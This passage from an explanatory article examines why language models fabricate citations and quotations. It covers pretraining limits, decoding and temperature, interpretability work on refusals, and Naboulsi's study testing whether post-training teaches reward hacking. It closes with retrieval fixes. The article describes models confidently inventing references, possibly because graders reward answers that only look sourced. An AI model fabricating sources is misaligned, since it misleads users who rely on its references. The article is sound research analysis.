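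*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proves that, for random facts, a model with limited memory minimises its training loss by being highly confident about every real fact and equally confident about some false ones. It could instead express doubt about everything it had stored badly, but its loss would be higher. Similarly, a doorman who remembers only the initials of the people on a guest list will admit every guest, but also any stranger with the right initials. This may be why a model can give an invented reference as confidently as a real one.

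These proofs assume facts without any pattern, but references have many patterns. For example, a paper on video avatars is unlikely to appear in a surgical journal. Limited model capacity should affect rare references most. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work on compression that explains why a model with limited capacity may favour frequent facts over rare ones.

### How often a reference has to appear

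Niimi tested this on GPT-4.1, using citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appeared in the training data. The model suggested five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without access to search. Of these 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched nothing.

Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count. Niimi scored accuracy by the similarity between the generated record and the real one, where 1 means identical. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the score. Citation counts explained 56% of the variation in accuracy.

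Niimi also identifies two thresholds. A fitted curve rises most steeply at about 90 citations, which Niimi interprets as the point where the model begins to shift from making up records to recalling them. Nearly verbatim recall begins at about 1,200 citations.

The upper threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of almost perfect records, a 2021 paper on tabular data with 1,248 citations. The records for some papers above it still had errors. The original paper on retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218 citations, but GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and listed a journal instead of a conference.

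The model also learned some fields before others. Its accuracy on titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. This makes sense, because people mention a paper's title and first author in blog posts and lectures but rarely give its page numbers outside a reference list.

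Niimi found no relationship between how often a paper is cited and the accuracy of the year, and concluded that the model guesses a year that suits the topic. The prompt is a simpler explanation. It asked for "recent" papers and included a template with the year 2023 filled in. In all four of the wrong records that Niimi prints next to the real ones, the model wrote 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. Topaz and colleagues used a different prompt, and years were among the most accurate fields in their test.

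Even when citations are repeated often in the training data, a model can still get them wrong if two papers resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow is the first author of both "Generative adversarial nets" (2014) and "Generative adversarial networks" (2020). GPT-4.1 attributed a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to him and several of his co-authors, but that title matches neither paper. Niimi compares this to a type of memory network in which similar stored patterns can merge, but presents the comparison as an analogy, not a demonstrated mechanism.

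The study is small, and OpenAI has released much better models since GPT-4.1. The citation counts date from October 2025, but the model's training data ended in June 2024, so some papers had fewer citations by then. The two thresholds are unlikely to hold for another model or field. The general pattern will probably hold up better, so there is reason to check the co-authors and page numbers of little-cited papers most carefully.

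### Filling in the rest of a reference

Decoding turns this patchy knowledge into a complete reference. In Niimi's "Mega" example, the model had the title and first author of a real paper but invented the other authors, and the process would have gone roughly like this:

1. The text so far ends with "Ma, X.," and the format calls for another author. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
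2. The decoder picks one, and the next surname turns out to be "Xu".
3. The software adds the name to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in the text marks "Xu" as a guess, so the model continues as though it were correct.
4. The same thing happens for the remaining authors, the year, the venue and the page numbers, until the reference looks complete.

No step checks whether a paper with these details exists. The model could in theory stop partway through the citation and output a statement that it can't supply the next author's name, but Kalai and Vempala point out that such a retraction is unlikely because retractions are rare in the training text.

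Even a small chance of error on each name makes a long list of co-authors unreliable. If a paper has five co-authors and the model has a 90% chance of writing each name correctly, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting the whole list right. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99% chance on each name. This helps explain why invented co-authors were so common in the test of 26 models, even when the first author was right.

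The calculation assumes that each name has a 90% chance of being correct if the earlier ones were. In practice, errors probably cluster, because a model that has memorised a record will get most of the names right, while one that has already written a wrong name has less information for predicting the next.

Miao and Kearns used simple models that predicted each field of a record only from the field before it. Such a model might correctly follow an actor with a real co-star, then follow the co-star with a film the actor wasn't in. Each neighbouring pair comes from a real record, but the whole record is false. GPT-4.1 uses all the earlier text, so it shouldn't make this exact mistake, but Niimi's Chitturi reference also joins pieces of several real papers.

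Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time does not in itself cause models to invent references, since any set of probabilities over whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token without changing what the model writes. They allow that a real model, with limited computation, may begin a reference that it can't complete truthfully. Token-by-token writing therefore explains how one error leads to others better than it explains why the model lacked the right answer.

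### What temperature changes

Temperature controls how strongly the decoder favours the most likely tokens. The decoder raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probabilities don't change at temperature 1, while at temperature 0, by convention, the decoder always takes the most likely token.

Suppose the real second author is Zhou, but the model slightly prefers Xu:

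| Next surname | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 100% | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| Zhou (correct) | 0% | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| Li | 0% | 11% | 20% | 26% |

The order never changes. Here a low temperature makes the answer worse, and at temperature 0 the decoder picks the wrong name every time.

A low temperature helps if the correct name is already the most likely one. In the example of the five co-authors, if the model gives each correct name a 90% probability at temperature 1, the decoder will pick the correct name every time at temperature 0, and the whole list will be right. But if 90% is how often the model's most likely name is correct, lowering the temperature doesn't correct the other 10%.

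To find out whether sampling caused an error, a user with access to the settings can repeat the request at temperature 0. If the error disappears, the model's first choice was right and sampling changed it. If the error remains, the problem is in the model's probabilities, and the user needs to supply the record or look it up. Answers hardly vary at temperature 0, even when the model gives them low probability. At that setting, getting the same answer ten times isn't evidence that it is true, and asking repeatedly for a paper's authors to see whether the answers vary is useless.

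Lowering the temperature can also reduce hallucination without contradicting Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because it makes the model's output less calibrated. But it adds no knowledge, so a model that gives every possible date of birth for a person the same probability will almost certainly be wrong at any temperature.

### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Assistants sometimes decline to answer, so a gap in a model's knowledge doesn't fully explain an invented reference. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it declined to answer and when it failed to decline. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

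The researchers found that the model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant something. If the question is about somebody familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this group and the model answers. If it is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

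This can also go wrong without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

Karpathy's name activated some of the same features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. The model had apparently begun to answer because it recognised his name, without recalling anything he had written. Once it had begun, it completed the answer with a plausible title.

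In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features with a different method, which makes the explanation more credible. They could steer a model towards refusing or hallucinating by changing its internal signals for known and unknown entities.

However, Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and in one experiment, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They also traced only a handful of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

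A user can run a rough version of this test without seeing inside the model. If the model names a suspicious paper by a famous researcher, the user can ask for one by an obscure researcher in the same field. If the model declines, the famous name may have triggered the first answer. If it also invents a paper for the obscure researcher, the famous name is a less likely explanation, and the cause may be the request itself or the model's later training.

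### Quotations

None of these experiments tested quotations, but the same causes should apply, some of them more strongly. Kalai and Vempala's exception for references depends on people listing the same paper in many places, whereas most of what people say in interviews appears in one article or none. Ordinary quotations are therefore more like facts about what someone ate for lunch than like references, and a base model asked for them should invent many.

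A language model can learn a person's opinions much more easily than their exact sentences. A journalist may make the same argument in a hundred columns but word it differently each time, so the model has a good basis for paraphrasing the argument but very little for quoting it. This would also explain why one person quoted in *The Future of Truth* accepted an invented line as a description of their work, "without the quotation marks".

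Models also easily get exact wording wrong, for the same reason they get author lists wrong. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each word right, it will reproduce a 30-word quotation exactly only 74% of the time. Most of these errors would be harmless in a paraphrase, where "drastic" can usually replace "savage", but inside quotation marks they misquote the source.

Famous lines appear often enough in pretraining data for a model to memorise them word for word. If the famous version is a misquotation, such as "Play it again, Sam", more repetition makes the model more likely to reproduce the error.

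If the familiar-name account is right, models should invent more quotations for well-known people than for obscure ones. When a user asks for Kara Swisher's views on AI, the model recognises her name, which may suppress a refusal even if the model can't recall a single sentence she wrote. The model should decline more often when it doesn't recognise the speaker. This would be easy to test by asking models for quotations from people at different levels of fame, with search turned off.

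When a user supplies a quotation and asks who said it, the question contains no name for the model to recognise. But famous names are still more common in the training data, and people tend to credit good lines to them. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to Voltaire for the line about defending to the death your right to say something, and 40% to Evelyn Beatrice Hall, who wrote it. The model will credit Hall in two answers out of five at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0.

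## Finding the cause in post-training and in the request for sources

A model's post-training and what the user asks for both affect whether the model invents a reference or responds that it has none.

### Why a guess beats silence

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares these tests to exams that don't deduct marks for mistakes, where an unsure student should always guess.

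Suppose a user asks for the source of a claim, and the best reference the model can produce has an 18% chance of being right. If a correct reference scores 1 point, and a wrong reference or none scores 0, guessing scores 0.18 points on average. A model trained to score well will therefore guess, and would do so even if the chance were 1%.

Now suppose that each error loses three points. The guess earns 0.18 × 1 − 0.82 × 3 = −2.28 points on average, while silence still earns 0. Guessing now scores better than silence only when the chance of being right is above 75%. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The preprint proposes such scoring as a remedy.

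Ordinary scoring can also make a model that guesses look better than one that declines to answer. Suppose two models can each give the right reference for 60 of 100 questions. For the other 40, one declines to answer and the other guesses, again with an 18% chance of being right. The guesser scores about 67 and the other model 60, so a developer who goes by the score will choose the guesser, even though it has also written about 33 wrong references.

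Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the preprint give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

This is a good argument that the incentive exists but weaker evidence that it causes invented references. None of the ten benchmarks asks for references, and the preprint reports no training experiment. It does give an example of a model guessing when it didn't have to. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know". Post-training also reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions, so it may make models less likely to repeat famous misquotations even if it encourages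 them to guess about obscure papers.

### When the grader doesn't check

In the exam comparison, the grader knows the right answer, so a wrong reference earns nothing. In preference training, the person or model comparing two answers may not look up their sources. To a grader who doesn't, an invented reference is as good as a real one, so the guess with an 18% chance of being right earns the full point every time.

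Training on judgments like these could teach a model to supply references even when it has none. This would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a proxy (whether the answer looks sourced) but does worse on the actual goal (whether it is sourced). Reward hacking doesn't require any intention to deceive.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this explanation with four experiments. Naboulsi pre-registered them, filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before putting any questions to the models.

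The 900 questions cover US federal case law, medicine and a broad range of other sciences, with 300 in each field. Within each field, they fall into three equal groups:

- Well-known questions ask for works that are widely cited.
- Obscure questions ask for real works with between 2 and 49 citations.
- Unanswerable questions ask for works that don't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any question that came close to a real work.

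The models are twelve checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of training, from three series of open models: Tülu 3 8B (8 billion weights), Tülu 3 70B, and OLMo 2 13B. Each series has a base model straight from pretraining, a version trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), a version further trained on preferences, and the final release. Comparing versions of the same model is more informative than comparing one developer's base model with another's assistant.

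Each checkpoint answered every question four times, at temperature 0 and without search. One prompt was the question alone, and the others each added an instruction:

- Give at least two academic citations.
- Write at least three substantial paragraphs.
- Admit uncertainty rather than guess at a source.

This produced 43,200 answers. A program looked up their citations in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search judged those it couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was. Citations that paired a real title with another paper's authors counted as fabricated, as did some with mismatched identifiers, but a wrong year or venue didn't count.

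### What asking for citations does

In the nine post-trained checkpoints, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. These are estimates from a statistical model that gives each kind of question equal weight. The raw share for the post-trained checkpoints rose less, from 39.5% to 68.9%.

The fall in the base models happened because all three mostly stopped citing anything when the prompt asked for citations. Base models often ignore instructions, so this isn't a sign of caution.

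A request for citations might also lead to a longer answer, which has more room for mistakes. The three-paragraph prompt tests this because it calls for a longer answer without mentioning sources. With that prompt, 45.5% of the post-trained checkpoints' answers contained fabrications, about 28 percentage points lower than with the request for citations. Length therefore explains part of the rise, but most of it comes from asking for citations.

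The request for citations did the most harm on well-known questions, where real papers were easiest to recall. Across all twelve checkpoints, it raised the raw rate from 16.2% to 44.9% on these questions, but only from 55.0% to 60.8% on unanswerable ones. One possible reason is that the prompt required at least two citations, so a model that could cite the one famous paper in question still had to find another. On unanswerable questions, the request for length raised the rate more than the request for citations did, to 68.1%.

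The rise was largest for questions on case law, from 17.9% to 53.7%, partly because answers about law contained more citations than answers in the other two fields when the prompt asked for sources.

The instruction to admit uncertainty had the opposite effect, cutting the rate across all the checkpoints from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure questions and from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable ones. Because each checkpoint's weights were the same under every prompt, much of the fabrication depends on what the user asks for and isn't a fixed property of the model.

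### Which stage of training adds the fabrications

The table shows the share of answers that contained a fabrication, across all four prompts. The figures in brackets are the share that contained any citation.

| Stage | Tülu 3, 8B | Tülu 3, 70B | OLMo 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.4% (21.3%) | 9.0% (18.7%) | 3.3% (5.3%) |
| After example answers | 35.6% (61.5%) | 28.5% (66.6%) | 34.1% (54.9%) |
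| After preferences | 51.1% (79.8%) | 40.7% (84.1%) | 49.4% (76.1%) |
| Final release | 52.8% (80.3%) | 40.7% (84.2%) | 48.9% (76.3%) |

Between 60% and 68% of the rise appears after training on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training accounts for nearly all the rest. The last stage, which in Tülu 3 uses rewards for answers that a program can check, makes almost no difference.

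We can use the figures in brackets to calculate the share of answers with citations that contain a fabrication. In the 70B series, this share is about 48% for both the base model and the final release. In OLMo 2, it goes from 62% to 64%. Only the 8B series gets clearly worse, from 44% to 66%. In the other two series, post-training made the models cite far more often, but an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabrication as before.

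This comparison is rough, because the base models were given different questions and prompts from the finished models. Still, it suggests that the base models already could not produce reliable references, which fits the explanations from pretraining. Post-training then taught them to supply references much more often.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication fastest on the obscure questions. These questions have real answers, but the model is unlikely to recall them, so rewarding it for looking well sourced should especially encourage fabrication.

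Fabrication rose steeply on obscure questions, from an estimated 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply on well-known ones. With each stage of training, the odds of a fabrication grew 9% more on obscure questions than on well-known ones (95% interval: 2% less to 21% more). Naboulsi reports this as a failed prediction. On unanswerable questions, the odds grew more slowly, perhaps because the rate was already high.

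The failure was hard to interpret at first because the study was smaller than planned. Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but tested only 12, so the study had a 27% chance of missing an effect of the size it was designed to find. Naboulsi then added three of the registered checkpoints, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B, which reduced that chance to 17%. The prediction failed again. This time the odds grew 7% less on obscure questions than on well-known ones, with an interval from 14% less to 1% more.

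The broad rise is fairly good evidence against a version of reward hacking in which the model fabricates mainly when a real reference is hard to find. It is weaker evidence against a cruder version, in which the grader merely likes to see references and so rewards them on every kind of question. A model that can't recall an obscure paper also has little way to distinguish it from one that doesn't exist. But the cruder version is easier to reconcile with almost any result, so the broad rise doesn't support it much either.

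In the larger set of models, asking for citations still raised fabrication in the post-trained checkpoints, from 35.2% to 74.9%. But it also raised the raw fabrication rate in the new Qwen base model, from 47.8% to 71.7%, so the fall in the other three base models is not a general rule. Naboulsi doesn't know why Qwen differs. Its pretraining data may have contained many questions paired with helpful answers, but the study can't test that.

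### What a careless grader would reward

The reward-hacking explanation holds only if the reward favours the answers of post-trained models. To test whether a simple reward would favour them, Naboulsi trained a small scoring program on answers from the Tülu models. It used only four features: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, how plausible the author names look, and how plausible the venues look. It had no information about whether the cited works exist.

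Naboulsi then gave the program 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the final release. It scored the final release's answer higher in 85.8% of pairs. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, this fell to 51.6%. Nearly all of those 904 were ties, so the result is weak evidence about whether plausible names and formatting raise a grader's scores. It does show that the program scored the final release higher mostly because of the number of citations.

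Nobody trained OLMo 2 or Tülu 3 with this program. The experiment shows that a grader who counts citations would favour models that fabricate more, but not that the graders in actual preference training did so. The textbook's malaria example, in which the preferred response quotes the CDC and the rejected one admits ignorance, suggests how preference data could have that effect. A developer would have to examine the data to find out whether it did.

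### A signal inside the model

The last experiment used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Naboulsi trained one on activity from the final Tülu 3 8B model as it processed 4,026 true and false statements about general subjects. The probe scored 0.947 on statements it hadn't seen. This score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

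When Naboulsi applied the same probe to real and fabricated citations, it scored 0.434. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so that score is indistinguishable from guessing. A new probe trained on citations from half the questions scored 0.886 on citations from the other half. Question difficulty doesn't explain the higher score, because a probe trained to predict difficulty scored only 0.522.

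The model's activity differs between real and fabricated citations, but this doesn't show that the model represents whether a citation is real. Real references may contain names that often occur together in the training data, and the probe may be detecting that instead. A probe can also find a difference that has no effect on what the model writes.

The deception explanation requires the model to represent a fabricated reference as a false statement. The first probe failed, so this experiment doesn't support that idea, but it doesn't rule it out either, since a probe can fail simply because the two tasks look different. Naboulsi had planned to test a 70B model but had the resources for only a compressed 8B one, so larger models may differ.

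### How far to trust the figures

The study is a preprint by a single author, Naboulsi, who also hand-labelled all the citations used to check the automatic judge. On 150 of these, the judge and the databases together agreed with the labels about 72% of the time, after weighting to match the full set. Of the citations they classified as fabricated, 78% had that label, and they caught 78% of all the citations with that label. No second person labelled the citations, so nobody knows how often another careful reader would have disagreed with Naboulsi.

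The 73.7% also depends on a correction. The original plan was to accept every citation that the databases seemed to confirm. When Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand, eight were fabricated, so the judge re-examined 6,852 that could have changed a result. Without the correction, asking for citations raises the rate from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for length shrinks from 28 points to 13. The direction of the effect is the same either way, but its size is much less certain than figures given to one decimal place suggest.

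The judge also became stricter during the run. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and about half of the rest, although the mix of material hadn't changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some stages of training more than others. The evidence is mixed for the four prompts, since one of two tests found that the shift affected them differently, mainly under the instruction to admit uncertainty. The comparisons between stages are therefore more reliable than any single fabrication rate.

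The results also cover only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Naboulsi had planned to include closed commercial models but tested none in this part of the study. The original base models cite so rarely that their low rates are a poor standard of honesty. The judge also didn't assess whether a real work supported the claim it was cited for, so the study doesn't measure unsupported citations.

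### Stricter requests

Two other studies tested commercial models. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. Thirty-six documents is a small sample for comparing four systems, but the second result suggests that if a user stops asking for references, the fabricated ones may disappear while the claims they were meant to support remain.

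Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, varied the requirements one at a time. They gave four models without search 144 questions and asked for a paragraph with five references. A program counted a reference as existing only if it closely matched a database record. A second version of the request also required the references to come from a given range of years, typically the last five.

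| Model | References found, no limit on year | References found, with a limit | Outside the range of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

The models nearly always gave a year within the range, but the papers they cited existed far less often. This is partly because the ranges all ended in 2025, and models have the least information about recent papers. The absolute figures are also too low, because the program left many references unresolved. Of the 35 unresolved references that the researchers checked by hand, four were real and 16 were fabricated.

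Xu and colleagues found that longer lists of references don't consistently raise the rate of invention, and results from Zhao, Tang and Qian fit this finding. When they asked for eight references in a survey of several approaches, Claude Sonnet's share of existing references rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, while Qwen's fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. A survey lets a model choose from a wider range of papers, which helps only if it can recall enough of them. Limiting publication years is more harmful because it excludes many of the papers a model could have recalled.

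A user can test whether the wording of a request caused a fabricated reference by repeating the question in new conversations, once without asking for sources and once asking for them without specifying how many or from which years. If the fabrication appears only with the original wording, relaxing the request may prevent the next one. If it appears every time, the cause is probably in the model, and the user is better off looking the reference up elsewhere.

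None of these studies tested requests for quotations, but asking for three quotations from a named person is similar to asking for two citations. In both cases, a model can produce the requested form without knowing a real example. A model that invents one would probably invent the other, and I expect invention to be more likely when the request is stricter, such as for a quotation from a particular year.

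### Reward hacking or following instructions

A model can fabricate citations without having been rewarded for it. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to follow instructions but can't check whether a paper exists, so when a user asks for two citations, it writes two, and some of them will be fabricated. Naboulsi acknowledges that this could explain the same results.

The timing supports the simpler explanation. Most of the rise comes from training on example answers, where the model learns to imitate text and has no reward to exploit. If many of the examples contain references, the model will learn to write references. Reward hacking could still have contributed indirectly, because some of the examples may come from older models that were trained on preferences. Reward hacking is a more plausible explanation for the further rise after preference training.

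The models fabricated less when the prompt asked them to admit uncertainty, which also fits this explanation. So does the experiment with years, in which the models met the part of the request that required only writing a suitable number. But that result fits reward hacking equally well, because a careless grader can see the year without looking anything up.

The two explanations are hard to separate, partly because they overlap. Developers reward models for following instructions, and a grader who sees the two citations a user asked for may record a success without checking either. If the model fabricates only because it is obeying the request, the developer can keep the reward unchanged and give the model a way to look papers up, or teach it that it may decline. If careless grading is also a cause, training will keep pushing the model towards fabrication until the developer changes what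 the grader checks.

Deciding between them requires changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi's study didn't do. A developer could take one model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and train three copies on the same prompts:

1. The first copy earns more for each reference, whether or not it exists.
2. The second earns more only for references that a database confirms.
3. The third earns nothing extra for references.

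The developer would then confirm that all three copies follow other instructions equally well and ask each for citations. If the first copy fabricates much more than the third, a careless reward can cause fabrication. If all three fabricate at the same rate, obedience is the better explanation. The second copy would show whether checking references during training reduces the problem or only makes the model cite less.

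Because so much of the rise comes before preference training, the experiment should also include a model trained on example answers that contain only references its developers have verified. If that model fabricates much less when asked for citations, the problem begins with the examples, and a better reward would be correcting behavior the model had already learned.

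## Fixing invented references with retrieval

If a model invents references because it can't recall real ones, the obvious fix is to let the system look them up. How well this works depends largely on how much of the reference the model still writes itself.

### From the question to the cited source

OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) answers scientific questions from a large collection of papers. Suppose a user asks it whether nurses make more dosing errors after several night shifts in a row.

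1. The system turns the question into searches. It uses the question itself for two of them, and a model writes keywords for a third. If the keywords leave out "in a row", that search will return papers on night work in general.
2. The main search covers 45 million open-access papers, in blocks of 250 words. Software has converted every block into a list of numbers, so that blocks with similar meanings have similar numbers, and the search returns the 100 blocks closest to the question. The other two searches add papers from an academic index and the web. The system may have only the abstract of a paper behind a paywall, and a very recent paper may be missing altogether.
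3. A second model reads the question alongside each block and scores how relevant the block is. The system also favours papers with more citations. An obscure paper that answers the question exactly can therefore lose its place to a famous one that nearly does.
4. The system places the best ten blocks before the model that will write the answer. A block may end just before the sentence that qualifies a finding. It may also describe a finding from some other paper, which the model then credits to the wrong study.
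5. The model drafts an answer, with markers that tie its claims to particular blocks. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. It can misread a block at this stage, or add a claim from its weights.
6. The model checks that every claim that needs a source has one, and inserts citations where they are missing. Software can then replace each marker with a full reference. If the model chose the wrong marker, the reader gets an accurate reference to the wrong paper.

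None of these errors produces an invented paper. Every block comes from a real paper, so every marker leads to a real paper as long as the software rejects markers that match no block. But many commercial systems seem less strict. If the model can type a link or reference as ordinary text, it can still write one from memory, even when it has good search results.

### OpenScholar and models without retrieval

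Asai and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer questions without retrieval and list the titles of the papers it cited. It fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations across fields such as computer science and biomedicine.

They then scored how well the citations supported the answers. The score combines the share of claims with adequate support and the share of citations that are relevant and necessary. It runs from 0 to 100 and is low if either share is low.

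| System | Computer science | Biomedicine | Neuroscience | Mixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval | 31.1 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 39.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| OpenScholar's own small model | 47.9 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 42.8 |

GPT-4o's scores near zero slightly exaggerate the difference. When it named a real paper from memory, the researchers judged the citation by the paper's abstract alone, but they judged the other systems' citations by the passages those systems had retrieved. GPT-4o would therefore have received no credit for a real paper that supported the claim only in its results section. Even so, it could not have scored well, because it invented at least 78% of its citations.

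The bottom row better shows what retrieval leaves unfixed. OpenScholar's small model cited real papers but scored only 42.8 to 56.8, because some claims lacked adequate support and some citations were irrelevant or unnecessary. Human experts may not do much better. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as experts did, and 16 scientists preferred its answers to expert-written ones 51% of the time. According to Nature Asia (2026), the developers caution that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

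GPT-4o is also an old model. Human Progress quotes later tests, run for *Nature*, in which GPT-5 with web access scored 55% for correctness on computer science questions, compared with 57% for a version of OpenScholar and 54% for scientists. Without web access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o. If the test was the same as before, that would still be around 40% of citations.

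### Letting software write the reference

A model can find the right paper and still get the reference wrong. When it retypes a database record, it may replace an unfamiliar name with a more common one. In one test, a model changed "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad".

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes and tests a tool that writes references so that the model doesn't have to. The model searches DBLP, a database of over six million computer science publications, chooses a paper, and passes only the paper's database key to the tool. The tool then fetches the record from DBLP, changes only the short label that the author uses to cite the paper, and writes the record to a file. The model receives the file's location but not its contents, so it can't alter a name or leave out a page number. If the key is invalid, the model gets an error message and can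 try again.

Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 rough descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for complete entries. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search only | Database search, model writes the entry | Database search, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, everything correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
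| Right paper, details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| No entry | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The database helped the model find the right paper, and copying the record prevented errors in the entry. With web search alone, the model found the right paper for 51.3% of the descriptions, and 55% of its entries for those papers were perfect. The database raised the share of right papers to 83.6%, but still only 56% of the entries for them were perfect when the model wrote them itself. When the software copied the record, every entry for the right paper was perfect.

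Wrong details disappeared once the model had the database, even when it typed the entries itself. The experiment therefore shows that having a program copy the entries prevents omissions, but not that it prevents wrong details. It probably does, because a model retyping thousands of records will presumably make some mistakes that a program copying them would not.

Copying got a perfect score, but Szeider took the correct answers from DBLP, so a record copied from DBLP was bound to match. Copying will also reproduce any mistakes in DBLP. All 104 papers were in DBLP, but not everything a user wants to cite will be.

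Copying the whole record removes the metadata errors and identifier mismatches that the model would have introduced. Software can copy a quotation in the same way. Copying doesn't affect which paper is chosen, and about 16% of the entries were still for the wrong one, mostly because the description was ambiguous. "Chaki ieee25", for instance, matches several papers in DBLP. Szeider points out that in normal use the model could show the user the candidates and ask which one they meant.

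### Reference entries from models with web search

Most people who ask a chatbot for a reference rely on its built-in web search. In April 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch reported how well this works for BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the entries of 931 papers, giving only the title and one or two authors. The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were famous, some had hardly any citations, and some dated from 2025 or 2026, most of them too recent to have been in the models' training data.

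The models used web search for 97.4% of the entries. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, invented 1.8%, took 1.0% from another paper and got the other 3.5% partly right. Only 14 of the 1,372 entries with an error mostly described a different paper.

Even these figures slightly overstate accuracy, because an author field counted as correct if it had the first author's surname, which was usually in the question. Requiring every author's surname lowers accuracy on that field from about 91% to 80%.

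The share of correct fields fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for recent ones, and accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% to 41.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that a model often finds the right paper and then fills in the details from memory. A model that copied from the page it found should do almost as well on an unfamiliar paper as on a famous one.

This is plausible, but the companies' software doesn't show whether a model copied a field or recalled it. Recent papers are also harder to find, because search engines and databases have had less time to index them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% on AI papers from 2025 to 34.6% on those from 2026. Its knowledge cutoff was October 2024, before either group appeared, so memory can't explain the drop.

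#### Correcting the entries

Rao and Callison-Burch then tested a program called clibib, which takes a DOI, web address or title and returns a record from publishers' and library databases. They connected it to the models in two ways:

- GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while they were searching the web.
- All three models first wrote their entries as before. The researchers' software then looked up each paper, and the model revised its entry in a separate step, with the database record in front of it and no search tools.

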